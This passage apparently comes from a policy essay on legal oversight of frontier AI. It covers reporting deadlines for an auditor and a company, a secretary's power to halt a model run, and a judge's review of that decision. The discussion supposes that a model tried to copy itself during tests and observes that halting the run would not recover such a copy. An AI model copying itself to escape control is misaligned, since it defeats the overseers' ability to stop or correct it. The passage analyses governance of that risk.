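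The deadline protects the company from officials who do nothing, but a secretary who is close to the company could also let the time run out. The auditor should therefore send the warning to the relevant committees of Congress at the same time, and the secretary should have to give written reasons for not acting. The July text also allows delay before the deadline starts running. The auditor has 72 hours to pass on a finding of imminent risk, and the company has 72 hours to report most serious incidents, so the warning could already be three days old by then. If the copying had succeeded, halting the run wouldn't recover the copy.

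Now suppose the company had refused a military contract the week before. The facts about the model would be the same, but the secretary would have another motive for stopping it. The chief scientist could ask to run the same 20 tests on two rivals' models. If those models tried to copy themselves just as often and the secretary still wanted to restrict only one company, a judge would have good reason to refuse to sign.
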